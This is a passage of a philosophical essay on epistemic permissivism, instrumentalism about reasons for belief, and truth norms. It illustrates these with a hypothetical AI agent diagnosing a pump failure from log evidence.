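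White's main target is extreme permissivism, the view that the same evidence could make it rational to believe something and equally rational to believe its negation. Suppose a juror's evidence about whether a defendant is guilty is like this. The juror could take a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random, and the evidence would allow either one. Weighing the evidence seems no more likely to lead to the truth than taking the pill, so it is unclear why the juror should bother weighing it. *On "Epistemic Permissiveness"* reconstructs White's arguments against the extreme view in detail and argues that they fail. A natural response is that a juror who takes the pill doesn't base the belief on the evidence, even if the evidence allows it. But this doesn't fully answer White, who was asking what basing the belief on the evidence would achieve.

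Jackson defends the extreme view in *The Case for Epistemic Options* (2026). She says that someone has epistemic options about a proposition when, given their evidence at a particular time, more than one of belief, disbelief and withholding judgment would be rational. She thinks other arguments for such options don't go far enough. In an example based on Blake Roeber's work, you walk towards a road sign until you can read "Exit 31". At some point on the way, your evidence supports believing that the sign says "Exit 31" and withholding judgment equally well. But such moments pass quickly, and disbelief is never one of the options. Another argument, suggested by Richard Pettigrew's work, is that belief risks error and withholding avoids it, so people who accept different amounts of risk may rationally differ in what they believe. This too gives a choice only between withholding and one of the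 other attitudes.

Jackson's own argument is that belief, disbelief and withholding judgment can all be rational when the evidence on each side is of a different kind and hard to add up. When two equally reliable experts contradict each other, their testimony balances out, the probability is about 0.5, and we should withhold judgment. But a football team deciding whether to draft a quarterback may have excellent statistics about him, discouraging film of his play under pressure, and coaches and scouts who disagree about his character. The team has no common scale for weighing these. In such cases, Jackson says, the evidence gives the proposition only a wide range of probabilities on both sides of 0.5. It doesn't favour belief or disbelief, and it isn't balanced in the way that would require withholding judgment.

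Jackson lists accident reconstruction among the places where we should expect such cases, and the pump agent's original evidence looks like one. It consists of an instrument reading, a technician's remark about a noise, a gap in the temperature data, and some general knowledge whose source nobody can trace. Earlier we gave the agent a prior of 0.20 and the alarms a likelihood ratio of 8, which gave P a probability of 0.67. Jackson would doubt that the evidence justifies such exact numbers. If any prior from 0.10 to 0.40 and any likelihood ratio from 3 to 12 is reasonable, the probability of P could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.89. On her view, the agent could then rationally believe P, believe that P is false, or withhold judgment. An independent test whose result is three times as likely if the seal failed first would raise the range to between 0.50 and 0.96. Disbelief would no longer be rational,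 but the agent could still either believe P or withhold judgment.

Jackson's second argument is from inference to the best explanation. We often rationally believe whatever best explains our evidence. But explanations can be good in different ways. One may be simpler, for example, and another may cover more of the facts. Sometimes two incompatible explanations are both good enough to accept by our ordinary standards, and neither is better than the other. Jackson thinks we may then rationally believe either. In the pump case, a leaking seal could have let water into the bearing, or a worn bearing could have shaken the seal loose. The first explains the order of the alarms, and the second explains the noise.

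Defenders of uniqueness can say that one party to an apparently reasonable disagreement has made a mistake, or that the evidence makes only one attitude rational but that this attitude is itself imprecise (Forrester 2024, *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support*). The second response suits the pump case well. If the evidence supports a range from 0.25 to 0.89, the fitting attitude is a similarly imprecise degree of confidence, and anyone who believes or disbelieves P outright has gone further than the evidence. Jackson objects that a similar proposal, that we should withhold judgment whenever the evidence is complicated, would force us to give up too many ordinary beliefs. That is a real problem for people, who need to make up their minds about each other all the time. It seems less serious for an agent that can report the range to the operator, who may find it more useful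 than either verdict.

If Jackson is right, we have to revise Prohibition, because we derived it by assuming that nobody can have adequate evidence for a proposition and for its negation at the same time. If adequate evidence is evidence that makes belief permissible, the agent in Jackson's three-option cases has both. But her view is compatible with Favouring. She compares epistemic options to the choice between eggs and cereal for breakfast, where there are reasons for each and neither is required. Similarly, the leak alarm could be a reason to believe P and the noisy bearing a reason to believe not-P, even if the agent is permitted to believe either.

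The dispute affects how we should judge an agent that gives different answers when run repeatedly. Suppose the operator runs it five times on the original records, and it blames the seal three times and the bearing twice. According to White, at least two of those conclusions were irrational, whereas Jackson's view allows that all five may have been rational. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so something like White's pill may have determined which part the agent blamed each time. Jackson would have to say that this is no defect as long as each conclusion is based on evidence that supports it. If the agent's answers about Q differed between runs, she and White would both say that some of them were mistaken.

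## Does evidence give a reason only when the system has an aim?

According to epistemic instrumentalism, evidence gives a system a reason to believe something only when the system has an aim. On this view, the leak alarm gives the pump agent a reason to believe that the seal failed first (P) only because there is a reason to find out which part failed. Nobody has a reason to find out whether the log has an even number of entries (Q), so its 412 entries give the agent no reason to believe Q, even though they prove it.

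Instrumentalism is appealing partly because it explains why evidence matters using only reasons we already accept, namely people's reasons to take the means to their ends. Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, adds that even opponents find it hard to deny that following the evidence is useful. Its usefulness would explain why we pay attention to evidence and criticise people who ignore it. If evidence also had an authority unconnected with its usefulness, it would be a lucky coincidence that a practice we learned to value for its usefulness had that authority too.

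### How an aim and evidence combine

Steglich-Petersen and Skipper, in *Instrumental reasons for belief*, apply Kolodny's principle about means and ends to belief. The aim is a true belief about whether p, and the means is believing p. The strength of our reason to believe p therefore depends on how much reason we have to pursue that aim and on how likely p is to be true. In their example, you are thinking of buying your niece a rubber duck and have a good reason to find out whether it contains harmful chemicals. This gives you a reason to look for more evidence. It also gives you a reason to believe that the duck contains these chemicals, because if it does, that belief would itself be the true belief you are aiming for.

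The principle doesn't specify how the two factors combine, but the simplest way is to multiply them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the factory's need to know what broke gives the agent a reason of strength 10 to settle the question. On the original records, the probability of P was about 0.67, so the agent had a reason of strength 6.7 to believe P and one of strength 3.3 to believe that P is false. Both reasons come from the same aim, and the evidence makes one stronger than the other. A laboratory result that raised the probability to 0.95 would change the strengths to 9.5 and 0.5. The probability of Q is practically 1, but the agent's reason to settle whether Q is true has strength 0, so its reason to believe Q also has strength 0.

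On Steglich-Petersen and Skipper's view, the agent has a tiny reason to believe even something its evidence makes improbable. This may seem wrong because the reason is hard to notice next to the much stronger reason to disbelieve it. They compare it with a reason to buy a lottery ticket. If you want to be rich, the tiny chance of winning is a tiny reason to buy one, though the price easily outweighs it.

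Steglich-Petersen and Skipper also argue that our reason to believe P can get stronger even when the evidence for P is already conclusive. Of the two factors, only the evidence has an upper limit, since it can't do more than make P certain, while the need to know about P can always grow. If the factory were about to order new seals for two hundred pumps, the agent would have a stronger reason to believe P on the same evidence.

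Balanced evidence is harder to explain. If you like cake and ice cream equally, you may choose either, but if two equally good studies support opposite conclusions, you may not simply pick one to believe. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper point out that we aim both to believe what is true and to avoid believing what is false, and that many philosophers think the second aim matters more. Suppose a false belief counts three times as heavily against believing as a true belief counts in favour. At a probability of 0.5, believing P scores 0.5 − 3 × 0.5, or −1, and so does disbelieving it. Suspending judgment scores 0, so the agent should suspend. With this ratio, believing P beats suspending only when its probability is above 0.75. Such a ratio is hard to justify, and Steglich-Petersen and Skipper admit that a quick argument for giving more weight to avoiding error is surprisingly difficult to defend.

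This doesn't yet explain what is wrong with believing that the number of entries is odd. If the agent has no reason to settle the question, it seems to have no reason to avoid the wrong answer either. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper explain the error with a different principle, which forbids incoherence. If you have an aim and think some means is necessary for it, you are irrational unless you take the means or give up the aim. They suppose that every belief comes with an aim of believing truly, either because the believer has that aim or because the belief has that function. An agent that believes the number is odd while knowing there are 412 entries therefore has the aim but doesn't take the necessary means. An agent with no view about the number hasn't taken up the aim, so it isn't incoherent.

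So on their account the agent is wrong to believe the negation of Q, but has no reason to believe Q. This conclusion depends on the claim that belief aims at truth. If the agent's internal states are only supposed to match what people write, as Hofweber and colleagues argue about models that have only been pre-trained, a state can be inaccurate without conflicting with any aim of its own.

### The too-few-reasons objection

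In 2003, the philosopher Thomas Kelly objected that we can gain reasons to believe things we have no wish to know. He doesn't care whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed or whether Hubert Humphrey was an only child, and no goal of his would go better if he had true beliefs about these things. But if he stumbled on strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he says in a passage quoted by Müller and Díaz, in *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, he would have strong reasons to believe it. They would be the same reasons he would have had if he had gone looking for the evidence because he wanted to know. (Kelly's own view is that these reasons don't depend on our goals.)

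Mark Schroeder named this the too-few-reasons objection, because instrumentalism seems to leave out reasons that people have. The objection also covers cases where someone wants *not* to know something. Côté-Bouchard's *Two Types of Epistemic Instrumentalism* adapts a case from Kelly in which Max is avoiding news of a television finale he plans to watch that night. A colleague comes in shouting that a certain character dies. Max wishes he hadn't heard, but he now seems to have an excellent reason to believe it.

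Sharadin (2016), in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the reason to believe in accord with the evidence*, presents the difficulty as three claims that can't all be true:

1. The reason to believe in accord with the evidence is a reason for everyone.
2. It is an instrumental reason.
3. Instrumental reasons are never reasons for everyone.

Kelly rejects the second claim. Instrumentalists have to reject the first or the third.

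Q looks like a case of the same kind, since the agent came across conclusive evidence for it while looking for something else. But we make several judgments about such cases at once. In another of Côté-Bouchard's examples, Nancy has no interest in the official beverage of the state of Delaware, and a very reliable friend tells her that it is milk. It would be rational and justified for her to believe him, and she has reasons not to disbelieve him. Both could be true even if nothing favoured her having a belief on the subject. The objection needs a further judgment, that the evidence makes it better for her to believe than to have no view. This is hard to separate from the other judgments in Nancy's case, because her friend has just told her and she can hardly avoid taking some attitude. It is much less compelling in the case of Q, where it is easy to separate.

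### Denying that there is a reason

The most direct reply is to accept that people in Kelly's cases have no reason to believe. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper attribute this strategy to David Papineau. It fits the intuition about Q, but implies that Kelly has no reason to believe that Russell was left-handed, however strong the evidence he finds.

Hannon and Woodard, in *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*, object to the related claim that reasons to believe on evidence disappear when someone has a strong practical interest in ignoring it. In one of their examples, a mother who believes her son is innocent, against clear evidence of his guilt, is open to criticism however much the belief would help her. In another, someone decides for no reason that Central Park has 1,765,920 blades of grass. We want to be able to criticise this person too, although the number doesn't affect anything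 anybody cares about.

But both of these people hold a belief that their evidence doesn't support. Someone who denies that evidence always favours belief can criticise them for incoherence, as Steglich-Petersen and Skipper do, or say that they break a general rule against believing without evidence. A closer parallel to Q would be a park-keeper who has a file containing a reliable count of the blades of grass but never forms a belief about the total. It is hard to find anything wrong with that. So denying that the evidence gives a reason to believe is more plausible than Kelly's examples suggest, as long as an instrumentalist can explain separately why we may not believe against the evidence.

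### Aims the agent should have

Other instrumentalists say that our reasons depend on the aims we should have, whether or not we have them. Müller and Díaz call this the normative reply and attribute it to Steglich-Petersen and Christopher Cowie. In Steglich-Petersen's example, someone has a strong practical reason to find out whether a lawn repair kit harms the environment. Even if this person doesn't care about the environment, evidence that the kit is harmful still gives them a reason to believe it is, because they had a reason to want to know.

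This helps with some of the cases that are problems for a view based on actual aims. If the pump agent doesn't care whether the leak sensor was working, but should, then evidence about the sensor gives it a reason to form a belief about it. Suppose the logger writes every event to the file twice, so that an odd number of entries would show that one had been lost. The agent should then care whether the number is even, and the count of 412 gives it a reason to believe Q, even if it hasn't noticed why Q matters. In the original case the logger doesn't write events twice, so the reply still implies that the agent has no reason to believe Q.

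On this account, the same is true of Russell's left-handedness unless Kelly has some reason to care about it. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper allow that this reason need not be narrowly practical, since moral, aesthetic or purely intellectual values can also give us a reason to seek the truth, as with the nature of black holes. But most people have no more intellectual reason to know which hand Russell wrote with than to know how many people in the world are singing in falsetto.

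One could avoid this by saying that every true belief has some value in itself. There would then always be a weak reason to believe what the evidence supports. This would also explain how there could be a reason to believe Q that is much weaker than the reason to believe P. Hannon and Woodard think that some truths have no value at all, and quote Patrick Bondy's remark that it seems "dogmatic and a little bit desperate" to claim that everyone values every true belief. That remark is about what people actually value, so a defender could reply that truth is worth having whether or not anyone values it. The defender would then need to argue that a true belief about the parity of a file is worth having.

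The normative reply has another drawback. Many people were attracted to instrumentalism because it seemed to explain reasons to believe in terms of ordinary psychological facts about what people want. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper acknowledge that those facts aren't enough if the explanation starts from what people *should* want.

### Why evidence looks like a reason by itself

Instrumentalists who deny that Kelly has a reason still have to explain why he seems to have one. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper say that we usually leave the aim out when we talk about reasons. We say that the risk of falling is a reason not to climb a cliff without ropes, and don't add that the climber wants to stay alive. Similarly, we call the leak alarm a reason to believe P because everyone assumes that someone wants to know about the pump. We mention the aim only when someone questions it. If a friend recited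 endless trivialities that followed from your evidence, you could fairly object that you didn't care about them. On this view, you would mean that you had no reason to believe them.

One objection is that it would be strange to hear the friend's trivialities and not come to believe them. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper agree that this would be regrettable, but only because a useful disposition would have failed. People automatically form beliefs when they get evidence, which serves them well overall because they often have a reason to want the truth. It doesn't follow that they have a reason for each belief they form this way.

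This explains ordinary talk better than it explains Kelly's cases, because Kelly says that he doesn't care about Russell's hand. Many philosophers accept that description and still think he has a reason, so they can't be assuming that he cares. Sharadin also denies that the reason is universal, and tries to explain why we think and act as if it were. Willoughby suggests that we treat evidence as always giving a reason as a rule of thumb, which is efficient because following the evidence helps almost everyone almost all the time. The rule is wrong in unusual cases, but those mistakes do little harm outside philosophy.

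Willoughby's explanation seems to predict too much when applied to Q. If we treated evidence as always giving a reason, we would feel that the agent has a reason to believe Q, and many people don't. A possible reply is that the rule of thumb applies only when a question has come up. Kelly raises the question of Russell's hand when he describes finding the evidence, but nobody reading a log normally asks whether the number of entries is even.

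### Norms and their authority

Some instrumentalists ask why we should follow general norms, such as "believe only what your evidence supports", rather than asking about one belief at a time. Côté-Bouchard distinguishes two views that philosophers often treat as one. Instrumentalism about the *content* of norms is the view that epistemic norms require us to take the means to epistemic ends, such as believing the truth and avoiding error. Instrumentalism about their *source* is the view that we have reason to follow epistemic norms because, and insofar as, doing so serves our ends. On this second view, the ends can be of any kind and the norms can have any content.

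He compares this with two ways of basing morality on God's commands. One view is that being moral consists in doing what God commands, but that we should be moral because it helps people flourish. The other is that being moral consists in maximising happiness, but that we should be moral because God commands it. Someone can hold either view without the other, and the same is true of the two kinds of epistemic instrumentalism.

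The two views have different problems with Q. If the content of the norms depends on the agent's epistemic ends, and the agent has no interest in whether the number is even, then believing Q can't be epistemically rational, even though it would fit the agent's evidence perfectly. If only the source of the norms depends on those ends, believing Q can be epistemically rational, but it is unclear whether the agent has any reason to conform to the norm that makes it so. Côté-Bouchard argues that two popular replies to Kelly are available only to the second view. One appeals to practical as well as epistemic ends, and the other to the benefits of following a rule over time. Neither gives the agent an epistemic end regarding Q, which the first view needs.

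Hilary Kornblith gives an especially ambitious version of the first reply. As McGrath explains in *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, Kornblith holds that a creature that uses its beliefs to work out costs and benefits has a reason to follow norms directed at truth, whatever it wants. For example, someone choosing between two toasters needs accurate beliefs about what would happen if they bought each one. This is surely right about the toasters, but the number of entries in the log may never matter to any decision the agent makes.

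Schroeder suggests that a false belief about how many moons Jupiter has might lead to other false beliefs, and eventually to Mary's having trouble buying new shoes. In a passage quoted by Müller and Díaz, he concludes that for any proposition, Mary has a reason to believe it "only if it is true". This is most naturally read as a warning against false beliefs. An agent that believed the number of entries was odd might wrongly conclude that it had miscounted, a risk it would not face if it had no belief about the number.

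Willoughby also draws on Schroeder's point that an accurate belief might matter later. The winning question on a quiz show could be about Delaware's official beverage, so Nancy has some reason to believe her friend now, and doing so takes almost no effort. This point applies less well to Q, because the agent can work out Q from the log if anyone asks, while Nancy may never hear the answer again. The agent doesn't need to form the belief in advance, so under Kolodny's principle it has no reason to.

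### Policies, embedded goals and shared rules

Defenders of a universal norm can also argue that a rule may be useful overall even if following it is sometimes useless. If we ignored evidence about everything that didn't currently interest us, we might get into the habit of ignoring evidence that mattered. Hannon and Woodard compare this reply to following a map. A generally reliable map gives you no reason to follow it where you reasonably think it will lead you astray. Similarly, it is unclear why a generally useful rule should give you a reason to believe something when you know that following it serves no one's ends.

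Willoughby considers how following epistemic norms serves a person's goals taken together. He calls being healthy an embedded goal because it helps with so many other things that almost everyone has reason to pursue it, including people who never think about their health. Following epistemic norms is embedded in the same way, since it helps us find coffee, carry out long-term plans, and keep the trust of people who rely on what we say. Its usefulness hardly changes, even though the details of what we want change all the time.

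Max, who is avoiding the television spoiler, has plenty of reasons to believe his colleague. If he kept insisting that he didn't believe the character had died, the colleague would feel distrusted and might lose respect for him. Willoughby then imagines an idealised Max whose only goal is to believe that the character survived. He says this Max has no epistemic reasons at all. On his view, Max's beliefs still violate epistemic norms, but the violation by itself has no normative significance.

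Willoughby suspects that no real agent has ever been like this. People don't have just one goal, but a program built to do one job might come closer. Suppose the pump agent cares about nothing except which part failed first. That gives it reasons to be accurate about the seal, the bearing, the sensors and anything else that bears on the answer, but not about the many subjects that don't. An agent with responsibility for the whole factory would have a much more embedded goal of following the evidence. On Willoughby's view, two agents with the same evidence could therefore differ in how far they had reason to respect it. (Whether training can give a system goals that count for this purpose is a further question.)

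Even the factory-wide agent doesn't automatically have a reason to believe Q. Willoughby argues that it has a reason to follow the epistemic norms, but he leaves open what they are. If one of them is to believe whatever your evidence supports, the agent has some reason to believe Q. If the norms only forbid believing what the evidence doesn't support, the agent can follow them perfectly without ever considering Q. Moving from single beliefs to norms therefore doesn't settle whether evidence always favours belief, because that depends on what the norms require.

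Hannon and Woodard argue that communities need epistemic norms. No one can find out everything alone, so we depend on what other people tell us and need them to form their beliefs responsibly. But people may be tempted to settle for weak evidence or to believe what is pleasant. When everyone follows the same rules of belief, we can rely on each other's conclusions without checking all the evidence. Communities therefore enforce these norms by teaching them, criticising people who break them, and trusting those people less. In their example, Alexei has strong evidence that his wife is having an affair, and believing it would destroy his marriage. The norm still applies to him, because it exists to protect the community's supply of reliable information, and it couldn't do so if people could exempt themselves by citing their private interests.

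A factory operator who acts on an agent's reports needs something similar. The operator can't check every log entry, so they need to know that the agent doesn't make things up, even about details that nobody expects to use. If the agent reported that the log had an odd number of entries without counting them, the operator would be right to trust the rest of the report less. But the operator would have no such reason to distrust an agent that had no view about the number and didn't mention it. A shared rule against careless belief protects the reliability of testimony without requiring anyone to form all the beliefs their evidence supports.

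A norm can also apply to someone who has no reason to follow it. Hannon and Woodard accept that epistemic norms can be in force for such a person, meaning that others can appropriately hold the person to account. This explains well why we criticise Alexei, but it doesn't show that his evidence gives him a positive reason to believe in the affair, which is what Kelly's objection was about.

### What people say about cases of indifference

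Both sides appeal to what seems right about people like Nancy. Müller and Díaz tested whether non-philosophers agree. They recruited Americans online and gave each of them one of three stories about someone who gets information she has no interest in. One was about Nancy, another about a woman who walks past a sign saying which family donated a tree, and the third about a woman who overhears the 323rd entry in the Wichita phone directory.

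Participants first judged whether four statements about the story were true: that the character was interested in the truth of the matter, that she preferred true to false beliefs about it, that a true belief would promote other goals of hers, and that she had reliable information. Kelly's objection requires the answer "false" to the first three and "true" to the fourth. Participants then rated other statements, including that the character ought to believe the information, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

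In the first study, 109 of 189 participants gave at least one answer inconsistent with Kelly's objection. The most common, from 69 people, was that the character did prefer true beliefs to false ones. In the second study, 174 of 301 gave at least one such answer, and 106 attributed that preference to the character. Müller and Díaz take this to suggest that people find it hard to imagine someone who doesn't care whether her beliefs are true.

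The main analysis included everyone who gave the expected answers to the other three statements, whatever they said about the character's goals. This left 88 people in the first study and 152 in the second. On average, these people agreed that the character ought to believe the information (5.50 and 5.63). A footnote to each study reports a test on what seem to be the 80 and 127 people who gave all four expected answers, and their means were almost the same, 5.44 and 5.64. The footnote results are the most awkward for instrumentalists who appeal only to a person's actual goals, because these participants had said that a true belief would not promote any other goal of the character's.

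Müller and Díaz also asked which instrumentalist reply best fits such judgments. In the first study, for example, participants rated whether ignoring the information could lead the character to make bad decisions later, whether it could lead her to other false beliefs, and whether she *should* prefer to follow the available information even if she doesn't. People who agreed with the last statement were more likely to say that she ought to believe the information (the correlation was 0.55 in the first study and 0.39 in the second). When all the replies were considered together, this was the only one that predicted that judgment in either study. The two statements about harmful consequences, which represented Kornblith's and Schroeder's replies and appeared only in the first study, did not correlate significantly with the judgment.

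Müller and Díaz conclude that the normative reply does best. However, someone who thinks that evidence is a reason whatever anyone's aims would also agree that the character should prefer to follow the evidence, since the statement leaves open why she should. Müller and Díaz reply that people agreed less with a statement that she ought to follow the information whatever anyone's preferences. That is true of the first study, where the mean ratings were 4.39 for that statement and 4.99 for the normative one. In the second study, with both statements reworded, the normative one was rated lower, at 4.70 against 4.82. We therefore can't tell from the data whether people think the reason comes from an aim she ought to have or from the evidence alone.

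They also provide little evidence about Q. All three characters saw or heard the information, so a participant who thought that doubting it would be silly had good reason to agree that the character ought to believe it. A better test for our purposes would be to ask participants whether someone who could easily infer a trivial fact, but never thinks about it, has missed something she had reason to believe.

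### Blame

In *Epistemic instrumentalism and the problem of epistemic blame*, Michelle Dyke (2024) raises a problem for most forms of instrumentalism other than her earlier view that epistemic reasons come from the aims of social groups. She points out that we sometimes rightly blame each other for violating epistemic norms, and blame seems to require that we were entitled to expect something better. But if your reasons to follow the evidence come from your own ends, ignoring it frustrates only those ends, and it is often unclear why other people were entitled to your compliance. Someone who fails to save money for a holiday may be foolish, but doesn't normally owe anyone an apology.

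The objection has less force against Hannon and Woodard, whose account starts from what people need from each other. If the norms exist so that we can rely on one another's testimony, each of us is entitled to expect others to follow them. Defenders of the normative reply can give a similar answer in many cases. If the agent should find out about the pump because the factory depends on it, the people who run the factory have grounds to complain when the agent ignores the leak alarm. Blame would be harder to explain when someone keeps a careless belief to themselves and it affects nobody else.

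An instrumentalist could say that such a belief is irrational but that nobody is in a position to blame the person for it. Feldman and Conee already separate these judgments, since they think the paranoid man's belief is unjustified but don't blame him for it. An instrumentalist who replies this way gives up some of the blame that Dyke thinks is warranted, and how much this matters depends on how much private epistemic blame we want to defend. The reply gives up nothing in the case of Q, because hardly anyone would blame the agent for having no belief about whether the number of entries is even. This is what we should expect if the agent had no reason to form one.

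### Believing something because of the evidence

McGrath argues that instrumentalists do a poor job of explaining how we base beliefs on reasons. For example, we see pouring rain and conclude that the picnic will be cancelled, or an estate agent looks at a client's finances and concludes that the client can't afford a house. Basing beliefs on reasons in this way may partly explain how we come to have knowledge.

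This is awkward for instrumentalists, who hold that the rain is a reason to believe the picnic is off only in combination with an aim of finding out. If we believe it for that reason, we would expect the aim to play some part in how we form the belief. But we usually just see the rain and draw the conclusion. Someone who had never cared about the picnic could draw it in exactly the same way as someone who had planned to go.

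An instrumentalist could compare belief with action again. A hiker steps back from a cliff edge because of the drop, without thinking about wanting to stay alive. The wish to live explains why the drop is a reason to step back, but the hiker responds to the drop. Similarly, the pump agent could be responding to the leak alarm, while its need to know about the pump explains why responding is worthwhile. The comparison is less convincing when someone has no relevant aim. If the hiker had no wish to live and no other reason to avoid falling, we would expect the drop to stop making the hiker step back, whereas the person who doesn't care about the picnic still concludes that it's off.

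Steglich-Petersen and Skipper could use the earlier point about automatic belief to reply that the indifferent person's belief comes from a generally useful disposition and isn't a response to a reason. But the belief seems as well connected to the evidence as the belief of someone who wanted to know. If one of them knows that the picnic is off because of the rain, the other surely does too. An instrumentalist would therefore do better to say that both beliefs are well-founded in Feldman and Conee's sense, because each fits the evidence and rests on it, and that the aim matters only to whether there was a reason to form the belief. If the pump agent happened to notice that 412 is even, its belief in Q could then be justified and properly based on the count, although it had no reason to form that belief. On this view, believing something for a reason, in the instrumentalist's sense, no longer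 explains why the belief amounts to knowledge, so the evidence has to explain that independently of the aim.

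## Can evidence give a reason without any aim?

If the leak alarm can make the pump agent's belief that the seal failed first (P) well-founded without an aim, perhaps it can also give the agent a reason to form that belief without one. Many philosophers think that evidence gives reasons to every believer, whatever the believer wants. Others think that the reasons come from the nature of belief, because belief aims at truth. Sceptics reply that evidence supports a belief only as a chess position supports a move, by the standards of a game that nobody has to care about. The agent's evidence that the log has an even number of entries (Q) is again the better test of these views, because it is easy to see why someone should believe P.

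### Reasons for every believer

Philosophers call a reason categorical if someone has it whatever their aims. Kelly uses his cases of unwanted evidence to argue that evidence gives categorical reasons. He and others also argue for this from the fact that we can't believe things for a reward. If someone offers you a large sum to believe that it isn't sunny today, you may try to believe it, but the money won't help you work out whether it's sunny. When we ask ourselves whether to believe something, we answer by settling whether it is true, a feature of deliberation that philosophers call transparency. The argument, as *The Game of Belief* (Maguire and Woods 2020) describes it, then adds that something is a reason for a belief only if we could hold the belief for that reason. We can believe something because of evidence but not because of a reward, so evidence can be a reason for belief and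 a reward can't.

This is a problem for anyone who thinks that all the benefits of a belief are reasons to hold it, but not for an instrumentalist who says that the relevant aim is a true belief about the matter, since a reward does nothing for that aim. It also has little bearing on Q. Anyone who asks whether the number of entries is even will use the count of 412 to answer, but transparency only concerns people who are already asking, so it doesn't show that the count was a reason to have a belief before anyone asked.

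*Hypothetical and Categorical Epistemic Normativity* examines a more ambitious argument that norms that depend on our aims would be impossible unless some epistemic norms applied regardless of them. In the pump case, the argument might go as follows. The factory's need for an answer gives the agent a reason to open the log only if the agent is justified in believing that the log will help. To be justified, the agent must be subject to epistemic norms. If those norms applied only because of another aim, the agent would need another justified belief about how to achieve that aim, and so on without end. So some epistemic norms must apply whatever the agent's aims.

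*Hypothetical and Categorical Epistemic Normativity* replies that a person can have justified beliefs without being bound by epistemic norms. This seems right, because Feldman and Conee's principle gives the conditions under which an attitude is justified but doesn't require anyone to have it. An instrumentalist can therefore accept that evidence justifies the agent's belief about the log, but deny that evidence gives reasons when there is no aim.

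If evidence does give categorical reasons, the agent has a stronger reason to believe Q than to believe P. A defender of the view can say that "stronger" describes only how well the evidence supports each proposition, not how much either belief matters. But then we may wonder why such a reason should matter to the agent. Rules of etiquette also apply to people who don't care about them, and those people can sensibly ask why they should comply. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard calls this kind of challenge "the normative question", and it is harder to answer when the reason serves nothing that anyone values.

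One possible answer is that nothing deeper explains why evidence counts in favour of belief. Glüer and Wikforss point out in *Reasons for Belief and Normativity* that many moral philosophers follow T. M. Scanlon in treating the idea of a reason for action as basic. Instrumentalists have to stop explaining somewhere too. They accept Kolodny's principle about means and ends, but not because accepting it serves some further end. Still, treating a relation as basic is most convincing where we can all see that it holds. Most people can see that a drop counts in favour of stepping back from a cliff edge, but many of them see nothing in favour of an agent starting to think about the parity of its log if it has never done so.

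An AI system would need beliefs and evidence to have categorical reasons, but it wouldn't need any goals. If a reason for a belief has to be something one could base the belief on, the system would also have to be able to believe things because of its evidence. Suppose the pump agent's conclusions could only follow the operator's hints. The leak alarm would still be evidence for P, but it couldn't be the agent's reason for believing P. According to Glüer and Wikforss, many think that a reason guides someone only if that person can recognise it *as* a reason. On that view, the agent would need to be able to judge that the alarm supports P, as well as infer P from it.

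### Readings of "belief aims at truth"

Perhaps evidence gives reasons because of the nature of belief itself. Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "belief aims at truth" in 1973. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, he used it to make several points: we assess beliefs as true or false, to believe something is to believe that it is true, and saying "I believe that p" generally carries a claim that p is true. Later writers use the phrase for a single feature that makes a state a belief and distinguishes it from imagining or supposing. They disagree about whether this feature is literally a goal, a norm, or just a fact about how beliefs work.

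David Velleman takes the aim to be a real goal or function. He doesn't think we can identify beliefs by how they lead to action, because imagining can move us in the same way. A child pretending to be an elephant, he thinks, may be moved by imagination to treat a chair as a pail of water and go through the motions of drinking from it. As Glüer and Wikforss (2013) summarise his view in *Aiming at Truth*, belief is distinctive because the mechanisms that regulate it were designed to track the truth. Someone's biased belief that a rival is incompetent may not respond to evidence at all, but it still counts as a belief because something has prevented those mechanisms from working as designed. A fantasy, by contrast, never had a tendency to track the truth.

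The philosopher David Owens objects that belief would then resemble guessing. A guess also aims at truth, but we can weigh that aim against others, such as by asking whether a guess is worth the risk, and we can decide when to stop thinking and guess. We can't do either with a belief. Some defenders of Velleman's approach, including Steglich-Petersen, deny that the aim of belief is so isolated from our other aims. Others reply that guessing is an act and believing is a state, so it isn't surprising that we control them differently.

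Nishi Shah raises another difficulty, which he calls the teleologist's dilemma. Wishful thinking sometimes produces beliefs, so the aim can't be so strong that only evidence ever influences what we believe. But if the aim is weak enough to allow wishful thinking, it doesn't explain why only evidence counts when we deliberate. Shah's solution is that the concept of belief contains the norm that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. Someone who deliberates about whether to believe something uses this concept, and is therefore disposed to consider only what bears on whether it is true. When we form beliefs without deliberating, we don't use the concept, so wishes can influence them. Critics reply that people often accept norms without being moved by them, and that Shah gives no good reason to think this one is different.

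Ralph Wedgwood also thinks that a norm is essential to belief, and compares this norm to the rules of chess. Something counts as a chess move only if we can assess it by those rules. Likewise, a state counts as a belief only if we can assess it as correct or incorrect according to whether it is true. A belief can still be incorrect, just as a chess move can be illegal.

Neither a built-in goal nor a built-in norm automatically gives the agent a reason to believe Q. Velleman's mechanisms regulate beliefs, so they have nothing to regulate in an agent with no belief about Q. Even if their function is also to *produce* true beliefs, they can perform it without producing every true belief they could, just as a heart doesn't malfunction by failing to pump as much blood as it could. Whether a built-in norm gives the agent a reason to believe Q depends on the norm's content.

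### Two truth norms

The norm might be to believe a proposition only if it is true, or to believe it if and only if it is true. They give different results in only one case:

| The proposition is | The agent | Believe only if true | Believe if and only if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | believes it | complies | complies |
| true | doesn't believe it | complies | violates |
| false | believes it | violates | violates |
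| false | doesn't believe it | complies | complies |

An agent with no beliefs complies with the "only if" norm, because the norm forbids false beliefs but doesn't require true ones.

To get the prohibition in the table, we have to say that if p is false, one ought not to believe it. The formula "if S ought to believe that p, then p", which the philosophers Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi consider, doesn't forbid anything. If p is false, it follows only that it isn't the case that S ought to believe p, not that S ought *not* to believe p.

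Neither norm mentions evidence, and some philosophers object that a norm about truth therefore can't guide anyone. To follow it, we would first have to find out what is true, which means already forming a belief on the question we wanted guidance on. A common reply, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that the norm guides us indirectly, through norms about evidence. We comply with it as well as we can by believing only what our evidence supports.

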